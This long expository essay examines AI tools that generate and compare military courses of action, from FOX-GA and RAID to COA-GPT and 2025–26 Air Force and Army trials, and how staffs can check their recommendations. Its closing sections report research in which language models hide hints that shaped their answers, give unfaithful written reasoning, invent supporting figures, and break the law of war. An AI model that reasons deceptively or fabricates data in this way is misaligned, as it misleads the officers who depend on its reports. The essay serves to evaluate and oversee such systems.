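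A recent Swedish program looks for variety after the search instead of during it. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which places up to 16 platoons of a mechanised battalion in 14 boxes on a map of Rådmansö, in central Sweden, to stop 16 enemy platoons advancing west. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to place all 16. The program starts with 256 placements spread across the possibilities, simulates the resulting battles, and makes new placements by moving one platoon or combining two good placements. For ten platoons it needs only about 4,500 simulations, which take around seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

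Schubert and colleagues argue that a program that shows only its best plan leaves the commander to accept or reject it, and that some commanders may end up ignoring the program. Theirs therefore sorts the plans into clusters and shows the best of each. To decide whether two plans belong together, it calculates

*difference* = 1 − (1 − *s*/*n*)(1 − *d*)

where *s* is the number of platoons in different boxes, *n* is the total number of platoons, and *d* is the gap between the plans' scores as a fraction of the whole range of scores. With seven platoons, moving one platoon and changing the score by half the range gives a difference of 4/7. Moving four platoons without changing the score also gives 4/7.

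Two clusters can look almost identical on the map. The difference between them may be useful to the commander because it shows that one platoon's position decides the battle, but they are not two distinct COAs in the doctrinal sense. The number of clusters is also a poor guide to how much choice the commander has. With seven platoons, the program produced 51 clusters, of which only two contained a plan that stopped the enemy. The other 49 would fail the suitability test, and showing them would be like briefing 49 throwaway COAs. A program should screen its alternatives before displaying them and report when only one survives.

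Neither program could have found South if nobody had entered the forest tracks on its map, so an officer should still ask what all the listed plans have in common.

### Enemy replies

FOX-GA wargames every plan against six scripted enemy COAs and ranks it by its average result. The average favours plans that work in many situations, but a plan can rank well and still do very badly in one of them. If the reserve drove south in only one of the six, North would rank above South, and the officer would not see that North's chance of success in that case was 30 per cent. A plain average also gives that case a one-in-six chance, although nobody has estimated how likely it is.

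Other designs test fewer enemy replies. In Schubert's program, the enemy platoons follow routes and timings recorded in a 2003 Swedish demonstration and do not react to the defenders. Park and colleagues would wargame friendly COAs only against the most likely enemy COA. A program built that way would test North against a reserve that stayed in its town and would not reveal the danger at the crossroads. *A coevolutionary approach to course of action generation and visualization* (Schlabach, Hillis and colleagues, 2004) went further than FOX-GA by evolving COAs for every side in a conflict, so the opponents were no longer limited to a script.

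The closest match to what the doctrine requires was the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making program (RAID), run by DARPA, the U.S. Defense Department's research agency. RAID predicted the moves of insurgents in a city battle by searching moves and countermoves for both sides. It produced a most likely and a most dangerous prediction, each with an estimate of its likelihood. In one game it identified an enemy team beside the friendly force as "cowardly". The commander left that flank without reinforcements, and the team never attacked.

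*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005 in which the same commander fought each scenario twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of four. The two games were several days apart, and the people playing the enemy did not know which support the commander had. RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. In the second experiment, it averaged 75.5 points and the staff averaged 72.3. This is weak evidence that RAID was better, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 18 about 24 per cent of the time. The results are stronger evidence that a program could roughly match four experienced people, although both sides could see every unit on the map. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the experiments did not test whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

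Later games gave each side only partial information and let the enemy hide and deceive. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) reports how well RAID and human staffs located the enemy. The test widened circles around the estimated positions until they contained half of the real ones. The radius needed was 76 metres or less in 60 per cent of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less in 60 per cent of the staffs' estimates.

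Kott and Milks compared RAID with people who had the same information instead of setting a fixed standard, because an estimate's error depends partly on how well the enemy hides. Their method would suit the brigade, whose intelligence officer could write down an estimate of the reserve's position and intentions before seeing the program's. But their measure leaves out the half of the enemy that is hardest to find, so a program could score well while putting the armoured reserve in the wrong town. The brigade should check the reserve's position separately.

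### Results by criterion

Schubert's program ranks plans by a single number. Without the parts that are the same for every plan, the formula is

*score* = 1.1*R* − 0.2*B*

where *R* is the strength of the enemy force that breaks through and *B* is the strength the defenders have left. A full-strength armoured battalion counts as 1.0, and lower scores are better. The weights make one unit of enemy strength that gets through as important as five and a half units of surviving defenders.

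In the Rådmansö scenario, a score below zero is supposed to mean that the defenders stopped the enemy, but the formula can produce one even when some of the enemy get through. If the defenders finished with a strength of 0.55 and an enemy force of 0.09 got past them, the score would be −0.011. A commander who saw only the total might think that nobody had broken through. The program already calculates *R* and *B*, so it could print them separately without any extra calculation.

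It also shows how the battle develops. In the best plan for seven platoons, one infantry platoon fights a delaying action in box 8 before five others win the decisive battle in box 12. An officer who doubts the result can find the fight it depends on and work through the calculation. The loss figures come from Fort Leavenworth tables, so the doubts about such tables apply here too. But an officer who distrusts them can at least see which battle to reconsider.

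Park and colleagues want a program to compare COAs by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. They also want it to give reasons for each predicted outcome, show the phase in which an advantage or disadvantage arises, and identify what might need adjusting. For North, it would report that the plan gains four hours on the march but may lose two extra companies at the crossroads. In their final outline, however, the program selects the COA most likely to succeed and then assesses that plan's strengths and weaknesses in detail. It would need to assess the runner-up in the same detail to show the colonel why North beat South.

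### What would reverse the choice

Schubert and colleagues ran their program with each number of platoons from 1 to 16 and found that the defenders needed at least seven to stop the enemy. A commander with seven therefore learns that the plan has no slack, because losing one platoon before the battle would change the outcome in the simulation, while a commander with ten has some to spare.

The recommended plan can also depend on the objective function. FOX-GA lets the officer choose between a score that rewards weakening the enemy and one that also rewards capturing ground. If the same plan wins under both, the officer doesn't need to choose between them. If not, the commander has to decide what the attack is for. FOX-GA could evaluate 3,000 COAs a minute on a 1990s workstation, so there is time to run this test.

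The brigade's program should report that South becomes the better plan if the chance of the reserve moving rises above one in three. If the staff enters 40 per cent and the program still recommends North, the reported threshold is not the actual basis for its recommendation. The threshold also helps the staff decide where to send its scouts, since a report about the reserve is more useful than one about something that could not change the decision.

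### Decision points and branches

CADET imitates a staff wargame by planning an action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction. When one friendly unit has to pass through another's positions, for example, the program assumes that enemy artillery within range will fire on it. It then assigns units to find the enemy guns and fire back. It stops after the counteraction because, according to Kott and colleagues, a fourth move would add detail without helping the user. The staff's wargame of North also stopped there.

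This produces a prepared response, but officers still have to find it in the schedule. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, describe a three-day trial in which each of two four-officer teams planned one operation by hand and another with tools that included CADET. The officers changed only 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in CADET's synchronization matrices, which Rasch and colleagues took as a sign that they agreed with the rest. But the officers also had trouble understanding the matrices, so they may have left some entries unchanged because they didn't understand them. Rasch and colleagues suggest that a matrix works as shorthand for one's own thinking but is a poor way to present someone else's. They caution that they ran too few sessions for statistically valid results.

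In a larger test, nine judges, most of them serving officers, graded matrices for five brigade attacks without knowing whether a staff or CADET had prepared them. Kott and colleagues added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's work to disguise it. On a scale where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4, though some judges strongly disliked the size of CADET's matrices. With CADET, a plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with an estimated 16 for a staff. But people had devised the underlying COA in every case, so the test showed that a program can work out the details of a plan but did not test whether it can choose one.

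The colonel needs something as short as the wargame's decision support matrix, and it must include any decision assumed in the program's score. Whenever the defenders win a fight in Schubert's simulation, the program tries up to 40 new arrangements for each surviving unit and continues with the best. The score therefore depends on the commander regrouping well after every victory, against an enemy whose route never changes.

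Another DARPA project, Deep Green, was meant to prepare those later choices. According to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008), it was to generate options for all sides, predict the likelihood of several possible futures, and have new options ready before the commander needed them. The brigade's most important choice to prepare is where to send Third Battalion.

### Risks and who bears them

A program can look for weaknesses in a plan without choosing between plans. Disciple-COA, which a team at George Mason University built for DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, critiqued COAs against the Army's nine principles of war, such as surprise and simplicity, and five tenets of successful operations, such as agility. Boicu, Tecuci and colleagues give an example in *Disciple-COA* involving the principle of security. The program checks whether an enemy reconnaissance unit is present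 and finds one, then checks whether the plan includes any action to destroy that unit and finds none. It therefore reports a weakness in security, identifying the enemy unit and stating that the plan does nothing to counter it.

These reasons are faithful because the program reached its verdict through these questions and answers. An officer can dispute any of them. For example, the officer might argue that the brigade has left the enemy scouts alone on purpose so that they will report a feint. The program learned its rules by working through examples with military experts, which also makes it possible to correct a bad rule.

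In July 1999, DARPA had experts grade Disciple-COA and three rival programs. Correctness counted for 50 per cent of the grade, justification for 30, and clarity and sources for the rest. Disciple-COA scored 115 per cent against the evaluators' model answers, because it received credit for sound criticisms that the evaluators had not listed. The next best program scored 70 per cent. The following month, four officers with no background in building such systems each taught Disciple-COA to apply two of the principles, taking less than three hours on average.

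Such a critic could have flagged that the original version of North had nobody watching the road out of the enemy's town, but it could not have determined whether that weakness mattered more than a four-hour delay. Principles of war often conflict, and a list of violations does not show which one a commander should accept.

CADET leaves that decision to the user. When a unit cannot arrive in time or has to attack at poor odds, the program finishes the schedule anyway and highlights the problem. Kott and colleagues found that officers often knew a solution the program lacked the knowledge to find, or were willing to accept the risk. A program that discarded every flawed plan without showing it to the user might have discarded North before anyone thought of putting Third Battalion in the wood.

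CADET also estimates how many soldiers and weapons and how much fuel each unit will have left. This partly shows who bears the risk, but the brigade would need more. Under North, the danger falls mainly on Third Battalion, on the villagers at the crossroads, and on the division, which could lose the use of the main road. The battalion commander can speak for the battalion, the legal adviser for the villagers, and the division commander for the division.

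### Limits and disagreements

A program has to list the important things its model leaves out, because its inputs do not show them. Schubert and colleagues disregard terrain and weather when they calculate the results of combat. A model like that would leave out the ridge that hides South from the enemy, and South would just be the slow route. A staff could check every number in the calculation without noticing that the ridge was missing.

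Searches that rely on chance may also give different answers when repeated. Schubert and colleagues ran theirs 100 times each for seven and ten platoons. Early in the search, the quality of the best plan found so far varied much more with seven platoons than with ten, probably because so few placements of seven stop the enemy. A commander who stopped the search early might get a losing plan when a winning one existed. The program should therefore report how long it searched and how often repeated runs produced the same recommendation.

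An officer may also disagree with the program. Hayes and Schlabach expected officers to reassess FOX-GA's plans and sometimes reject its rankings. When that happens, the record should keep both views. If the program puts the chance of the reserve moving at 20 per cent and the intelligence officer will say only that it is below half, the colonel should hear both, since the program's estimate is below the one-in-three threshold and the officer's could fall on either side of it.

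### What the program can report and what people must judge

A search program can report its inputs, its scores and the plans it tried without composing an explanation afterwards, as long as its designers make it save them. FOX-GA, for example, discards weaker plans in every generation, so a version that had to explain its choice would need to keep the best plan of each type. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) uses a language model to write COAs, and a language model does not automatically produce a comparable list of rejected plans.

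Even a perfect record describes only what happened inside the program. "North won 80 per cent of its battles against a reserve that stayed in town" may be accurate for the simulated battles, but people still have to judge whether the simulation resembles the actual river, whether the enemy commander has a reason to keep the reserve in town, whether two plans differ enough to give the colonel a real choice, and whether the likely harm to the village is lawful.

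Acceptable loss is the clearest case. The program can find the exchange rate between companies lost and hours at which North and South are equal, but it cannot find the right rate by searching longer. Schubert and colleagues made a similar judgement when they chose the weights in their formula. Printing such weights, with the name of whoever approved them, would let the colonel see that they are a person's judgement and replace them if necessary.

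### A recommendation for the bridge

The table compares the program's bare answer with a fuller recommendation it could have given at one o'clock. "Success" means taking the bridge by noon with at least eight companies fit to fight. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Bare answer | Full recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | North is optimal. | Choose North over South. Chance of success: 70% against 64%. |
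| Assumptions and data | | A drone saw the reserve in town at 11:20. It needs 90 minutes to reach the crossroads. Nobody has checked that the forest tracks are dry. |
| Alternative | | South: slower, behind the ridge. |
| Enemy replies | | Reserve stays (80% likely): North succeeds in 80% of runs, South in 65%. Reserve drives south (20% likely): North 30%, South 60%. |
| Results by criterion | | Bridge taken: North 06:00, South 10:00. Companies left if the reserve comes: North about 8, South about 10. |
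| What would reverse the choice | | A chance above one in three that the reserve will move. |
| Decision point | | By 05:15, decide whether to send Third Battalion to the crossroads. Scouts must watch the town road from 02:00. |
| Risks | | Third Battalion and the villagers face the most danger at the crossroads. The division could lose the main road. The commander must decide whether this is acceptable. |
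| Limits and disagreement | | The program did not test a reserve that leaves the road. The intelligence officer puts the chance of a move only at "below half", which could favour either plan. |

The colonel can read the full version in about a minute, and each officer can find something in it to check. The supply officer, who prefers South, might start with the drone sighting. It is an hour and forty minutes old, so the reserve could have reached the crossroads since then.

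## Trials of AI systems that write courses of action

FOX-GA and similar programs build plans, score them and can save the scores. Since 2024, American researchers and officers have also tried large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. A language model could fill in every row of the full recommendation for the bridge within a minute. It could do so without testing South, because it can write a plausible account of a wargame that nobody played.

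The trials have mostly measured speed and whether the plans were workable. DARPA's experts graded Disciple-COA partly on justification in 1999, but the published accounts of the newer trials include no such grade.

| Trial | What the AI did | Who judged the result | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | Wrote plans | A computer game | Points for crossings and kills; losses on each side |
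| Nellis, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | The Air Force | Whether each match was valid |
| Nellis, September 2025 | Wrote plans | The Air Force | "Viable and tactically valid" |
| Army War College, July 2025 | Proposed a plan and a policy | Researchers watching the exercises | Whether the plan held up in play; what the policy left out |
| Staff college, November 2025 | Refereed a wargame | Unnamed "senior observers" | Comparison with the work of experienced headquarters |
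| Thunderforge | Helped staffs to plan | The vendor | Time saved |

### COA-GPT and its score

Goecks and Waytowich, of the Army Research Laboratory, built COA-GPT on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. They gave the model the mission, a description of the terrain, the type and position of every unit on both sides, and a few lines of doctrine naming the main kinds of attack and defence. Within seconds it returned a plan with a name, a short overview and one order for each friendly unit. A commander could then ask for changes in plain English.

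They tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, on a mission much like the brigade's. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. Most of the seventeen enemy units went to fixed positions guarding the crossings and fired at whatever came within range. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each that retreated over a bridge.

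Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and each plan was run ten times in the game. With only text input and no human help, COA-GPT outscored the earlier AI methods on average. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of an expert human, who could steer the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT's units had to follow their first orders to the end. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Human feedback, which consisted of two scripted instructions, raised its scores. One instruction was to split most of the ground force into two groups and send them towards the enemy artillery, so part of the improved plan came from a person.

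The score gives equal weight to losing a friendly unit, destroying an enemy unit and getting a unit across the bridge. A plan that gets all sixteen units across, then destroys ten enemy units and loses ten of its own, scores 160. So does a plan that gets all sixteen across with no losses on either side. The brigade's colonel, who needs a force that can repel a counterattack, would regard the first result as a disaster.

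Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares this scoring to the body count, the tally of enemy dead by which the Pentagon measured progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the tally to please their superiors, and it could not measure the enemy's determination. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, argues that choosing the plan that kills the most enemies may mean rejecting an encirclement that would have avoided much of the fighting, or winning the battle but losing the war. He also objects that COA-GPT requires every unit's location to be known and leaves out friction, Clausewitz's term for the many small things that go wrong in war.

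The comparison with Vietnam is only partly fair. Nobody can inflate the count in a computer game, and Gallitelli himself thinks planners need such numbers to decide how many troops a task requires. But he is right that a high score is weak evidence of how a plan would fare against people. Goecks and Waytowich call their model of the enemy simplistic and want a future version to capture an enemy commander's intentions.

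Another problem is that COA-GPT runs the simulation after the commander has approved the plan. The Army's process puts the wargame before approval so that the commander can use the results.

COA-GPT's instructions require the overview of each plan to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others, which covers four of the Army's five screening criteria. For the fifth, completeness, the instructions require an order for every unit. None of the experiment's three measures assessed these explanations. The experiment's prompt also asked for only one plan, so the model had no others to distinguish it from. Because the template puts the overview before the orders, the model explained why its plan was feasible before it wrote the orders.

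### The Air Force trials at Nellis

The Air Force ran three two-week trials in 2025 under the name DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a unit that tests software in Las Vegas, hosted them. In the second trial, in July, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. The Air Force calls the tools' outputs COAs, though an Army staff would consider each one a small part of a COA.

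Accounts of the July trial differ in tone. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force says the software took roughly eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, but that the software's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example is a program choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

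Both accounts may be right, since people make mistakes too. But the number of options makes the machine's mistakes harder to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, although the Air Force says a single correction would have raised this above 90. If 90 of 300 options were invalid, an operator who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to check them all. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the tools could rank their options by the commander's intent. That would save time, but the operator would then need to know how the program had turned the intent into a ranking.

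The third trial, in September, came closer to real planning. The problems included airstrikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute that took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. People typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

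The operators worked at a disadvantage. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand and were deliberately put under stress. The problems were new to the tools too, but the company behind the best one had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material for its software, and the minute presumably does not include the time this took. The brigade's equivalent would be a program that receives perfectly organised running estimates.

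The comparison is also between the best of seven teams' tools and people in general. If all seven tools were really right 90 per cent of the time and each wrote 30 plans, the best would score about 97 per cent on average, through luck. That much luck cannot explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score somewhat lower next time.

Richards and Arrington say "viable and tactically valid" essentially means that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the forces available, which is close to the Army's test of feasibility. North and South would both pass this test, as would thirty slightly different versions of North. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports that the judges compared viable plans with one another or, like the judges of CADET, worked without knowing which plans a machine had written.

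Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. A plan can be workable and still need an experienced officer to finish it, so this description is compatible with the 97 per cent. Ohlund said the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The September trial therefore gave little evidence of whether the companies had fixed the fault with clouds.

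Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing COAs is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. In May 2026 the Air Force began to connect the steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes an experiment that linked three tools from different teams. One identified what was on the battlefield, one matched forces to it and one wrote COAs. A captain said his team could now do five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund was still analysing the data and gave no figure for viability.

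Errors add up along such a chain. If each tool is correct 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, three in a row will all be correct 91 per cent of the time, and thirteen in a row only 67 per cent. An officer who sees only the final plan cannot tell which tool went wrong. If the first tool mistook the enemy's armoured reserve for a supply column, the last could make no errors of its own and still produce a plan that fails to account for the reserve.

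According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, researchers in a later round measured how the work proceeded and how much of the operators' attention the tools freed. Ohlund said in the same source that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where operators must weigh trade-offs. The choice between North and South is such a problem, and a viability rate would not help grade it.

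### The Army's colleges

At the Army War College in July 2025, researchers watched a team of officers play a wargame with Donovan, a tool from the company Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound, but half an hour into the game the players realised that it ignored limits on resources. One player defended it anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

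The player gave the plan's source as a reason for it. Wilcox and Metcalf think the first answer anchored the team, so its later thinking stayed close to that answer even after the players found the flaw. They advise staffs to work on a problem themselves before giving it to a machine. The invented brigade had partly done this by setting its criteria before the program answered.

In a second exercise that month, Army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' proposals left out Taiwan, and Donovan never suggested it. Wilcox and Metcalf draw the broader conclusion that generative AI cannot reason its way to possibilities without precedent, because it works from patterns in past data. They call their evidence anecdotal, and one exercise is too little to support that conclusion. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and the students missed it too. Donovan was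 also running a 2024 model, and a newer one might well have raised the subject.

The anchoring is more likely to last because it depends on people as well as software. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but a staff that rarely found mistakes might take longer than half an hour to notice the next one.

At the Command and General Staff College in November 2025, people wrote the plans and an AI refereed the wargame. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that 32 students completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in an ordinary exercise. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written for Small Wars Journal by the instructors and students who ran the exercise, says that both groups completed nine turns "in total". If the two groups played nine between them, each played four or five, and the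 gain was about half as large as Hauck's figures suggest.

In each turn, the students entered their units' tasks and locations in a synchronization matrix. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel, new intelligence and what the commander needed to find out next. In the sixth turn, its output identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed, which anyone could check by adding up the fuel.

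The students also had to correct the model. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile attacks, and restated the situation when the exercise outgrew the amount of text the model could hold. They had 60 to 90 seconds to confer over each reply. Most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so unless the students read the replies beforehand or divided them up, they could check only parts of them.

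The organisers report that senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of experienced headquarters. They do not name the observers or say whether the observers knew how the students had produced the plans. Since the students had written the COAs, the judgement is mostly evidence of how well a staff plans with an AI referee, and it does not show how well the AI would plan alone.

Some of the numbers are open to question. The organisers count the nine turns as equivalent to 900 because, they say, each contained hundreds of random simulations. But none of the five components they list is a simulator, and a language model can write a table of average losses without running any simulations. Hauck reports that the AI included "128,000 different data points", but in the organisers' account 128,000 is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model could take in at once.

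### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology. It has used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks for a user, for planning at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims that this cut planning time by 36 per cent, but the page advertises the company's e-book and gives no method for the figure.

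If the figure is right, a saving of 36 per cent would give the brigade staff back almost an hour and a half of its four hours, enough for two more turns of wargaming. But a staff can also save time by leaving out South. Whether the saved time is a gain depends on which work the agents did faster and which work nobody did, and a single percentage does not distinguish between them.

Agent Network is the project in Hegseth's strategy that uses AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. It launched on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI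 tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). People still select the targets.

Richards and Arrington base their description of Agent Network on the department's announcement and cite no trial of the options it produces. Agent Network's speed makes one of the Nellis questions more pressing, because a commander who receives options in seconds can reject one that looks wrong but needs longer to notice that the list has no equivalent of South.

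### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Faithful reasons matter most for claims that nobody can check in time, such as how long the enemy commander will hesitate. The staff can test a stated reason by altering the fact it cites and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Suppose a language model recommends North because the forest tracks may be too wet for tanks. The staff changes only one line of the input, which now states that engineers have found the tracks firm. If the wet tracks were the deciding factor, the model should now recommend South or at least rate the two options closer. If it recommends North again and cites a shortage of fuel, it did not need the wet tracks to reach its answer.

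A language model's output is partly random, so the staff should run each version several times. If the model recommends North in nine runs out of ten before the change and two out of ten after it, a drop that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The staff should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the battalions' identifying numbers, to check that the model does not change its answer at every edit.

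A recommendation may rest on the stated reason even if it stays the same when the staff remove that reason. If wet tracks and a fuel shortage would each rule out South, removing one still leaves the other, so the staff would have to remove both. If the recommendation does change, this shows only that the model responds to the fact when somebody changes it.

Another group at the staff college came close to running this test. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), an instructor and two students describe a wargame in which a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies, and a language model decided the outcome. Under its ruling, the battalion kept 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy only 40. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's output listed strong air support and artillery, which the staff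 had unconsciously assumed would have little effect.

They reran the turn with weaker support. The battalion kept 65 per cent with weak artillery, 70 per cent with weak air support and 55 per cent when both were weak. They concluded that the model's logic had been sound. The reruns show that its rulings responded in the expected direction to the factors it had named, but not that 75 per cent was the right figure or that the support had produced it, because a model will probably give a lower number whenever its input describes support as weak.

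In the same wargame, the wording of the instructions also affected the model's rulings. When the staff listed every friendly action in detail, the rulings consistently favoured the friendly side. A shorter instruction that gave only the main effort and key tasks produced more realistic results. The staff had used the detailed wording for the first COA and tried both wordings on the second. A direct comparison of the COAs could therefore have favoured the first because of its prompt, and the staff could not have detected this from the model's explanations about artillery.

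Altering a stated reason cannot reveal an influence that the model leaves out, so researchers add an influence themselves and check whether the model acknowledges it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

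A staff could easily supply such a hint by accident. If the brigade's file includes an email saying that the division commander likes the northern road, a model might recommend North because of the email but justify the recommendation with a page about march times.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into a model's partly written reasoning and let the model continue. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that step. How much models relied on their written reasoning varied widely by task.

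Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked whether one thing was greater than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and argued plausibly each time. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did this for 13 per cent of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length first. The same Claude model usually concealed the hints in the test that used them, so a good result on one test of faithfulness does not guarantee a good result on another.

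All of these experiments used short questions, and the models from early 2025 are now several generations old. There is also contrary evidence in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), where Emmons and colleagues argue that written reasoning is harder to fake when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that has to add up four stages of a march on the page will probably use the sum it writes. But it can answer "two hours" without writing a paragraph about the enemy commander's character, so such a paragraph may not have affected the answer.

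*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Small models of the kind that might run on equipment in the field broke the law of war in up to almost 70 per cent of cases. Models committed fewer violations when they wrote out their reasoning first.

That result is encouraging but does not establish that the stated reasons were faithful, since writing at length might help a model in other ways. Li and colleagues also measure how often a model names the legal limits that apply and how often it obeys them. Comparing the two for each case would be informative because it would reveal any case in which a model mentions the villagers at the crossroads but still recommends shelling them. Such a case would show that the model's decisions do not always follow from what it writes.

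### A briefing with no comparison behind it

Suppose the colonel's staff had asked a language model for a decision matrix. The model uses the three criteria the colonel approved and the same weights, and its arithmetic is correct. But it writes that South would leave nine companies fit to fight because one would break down on the forest tracks, although nobody gave it any information about breakdowns.

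| Plan | Strength left | Time in hand | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 companies: 50 | 6 hours: 30 | 1 waiting move: 15 | 95 |
| South, from the staff's wargame | 10 companies: 75 | 2 hours: 10 | No waiting moves: 20 | 105 |
| South, from the language model | 9 companies: 62.5 | 2 hours: 10 | No waiting moves: 20 | 92.5 |

One invented company changes the result from a ten-point lead for South to a narrow win for North. If the model added a wargame record, a list of risks and a paragraph of disagreement, the briefing would contain everything the Army's manual requires, and a colonel checking it against the list of contents would not detect the invention.

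Tracing each figure to its source would catch the error. The staff's wargame record gives ten companies for South, so somebody would question the model's figure of nine and find no maintenance report to support it. This check works because the staff wargamed South themselves. If the program had replaced their work, they would have no other figure to compare with the model's.

An invented wargame is hard to keep consistent. An officer can follow one unit through the record and check where it is at each hour, which is how the staff found Third Battalion in two places at once. The times of reports, orders and marches must also agree.

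To check whether the model compared its preferred plan with a weak version of South, the officer who favours South should write the best version of that plan and have the model assess it. The staff can also start a fresh session and tell the model to argue for South. If the second briefing is as persuasive as the first, the polish of either briefing is not evidence that its plan is better, and the staff can concentrate on the factual claims that differ between them. They can also give the plans neutral names and reverse their order to see whether the model tends to prefer whichever comes first.

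The staff could use part of the time the program saves to test its answer, since twenty runs with altered inputs would take less than twenty minutes at the speeds reported from Nellis. The staff should also write down its own estimates of losses and of the enemy's likely move before anyone opens the briefing. An officer who has already written "ten" will question a briefing that says "nine", but may find the breakdown entirely believable if they read it before making an estimate.
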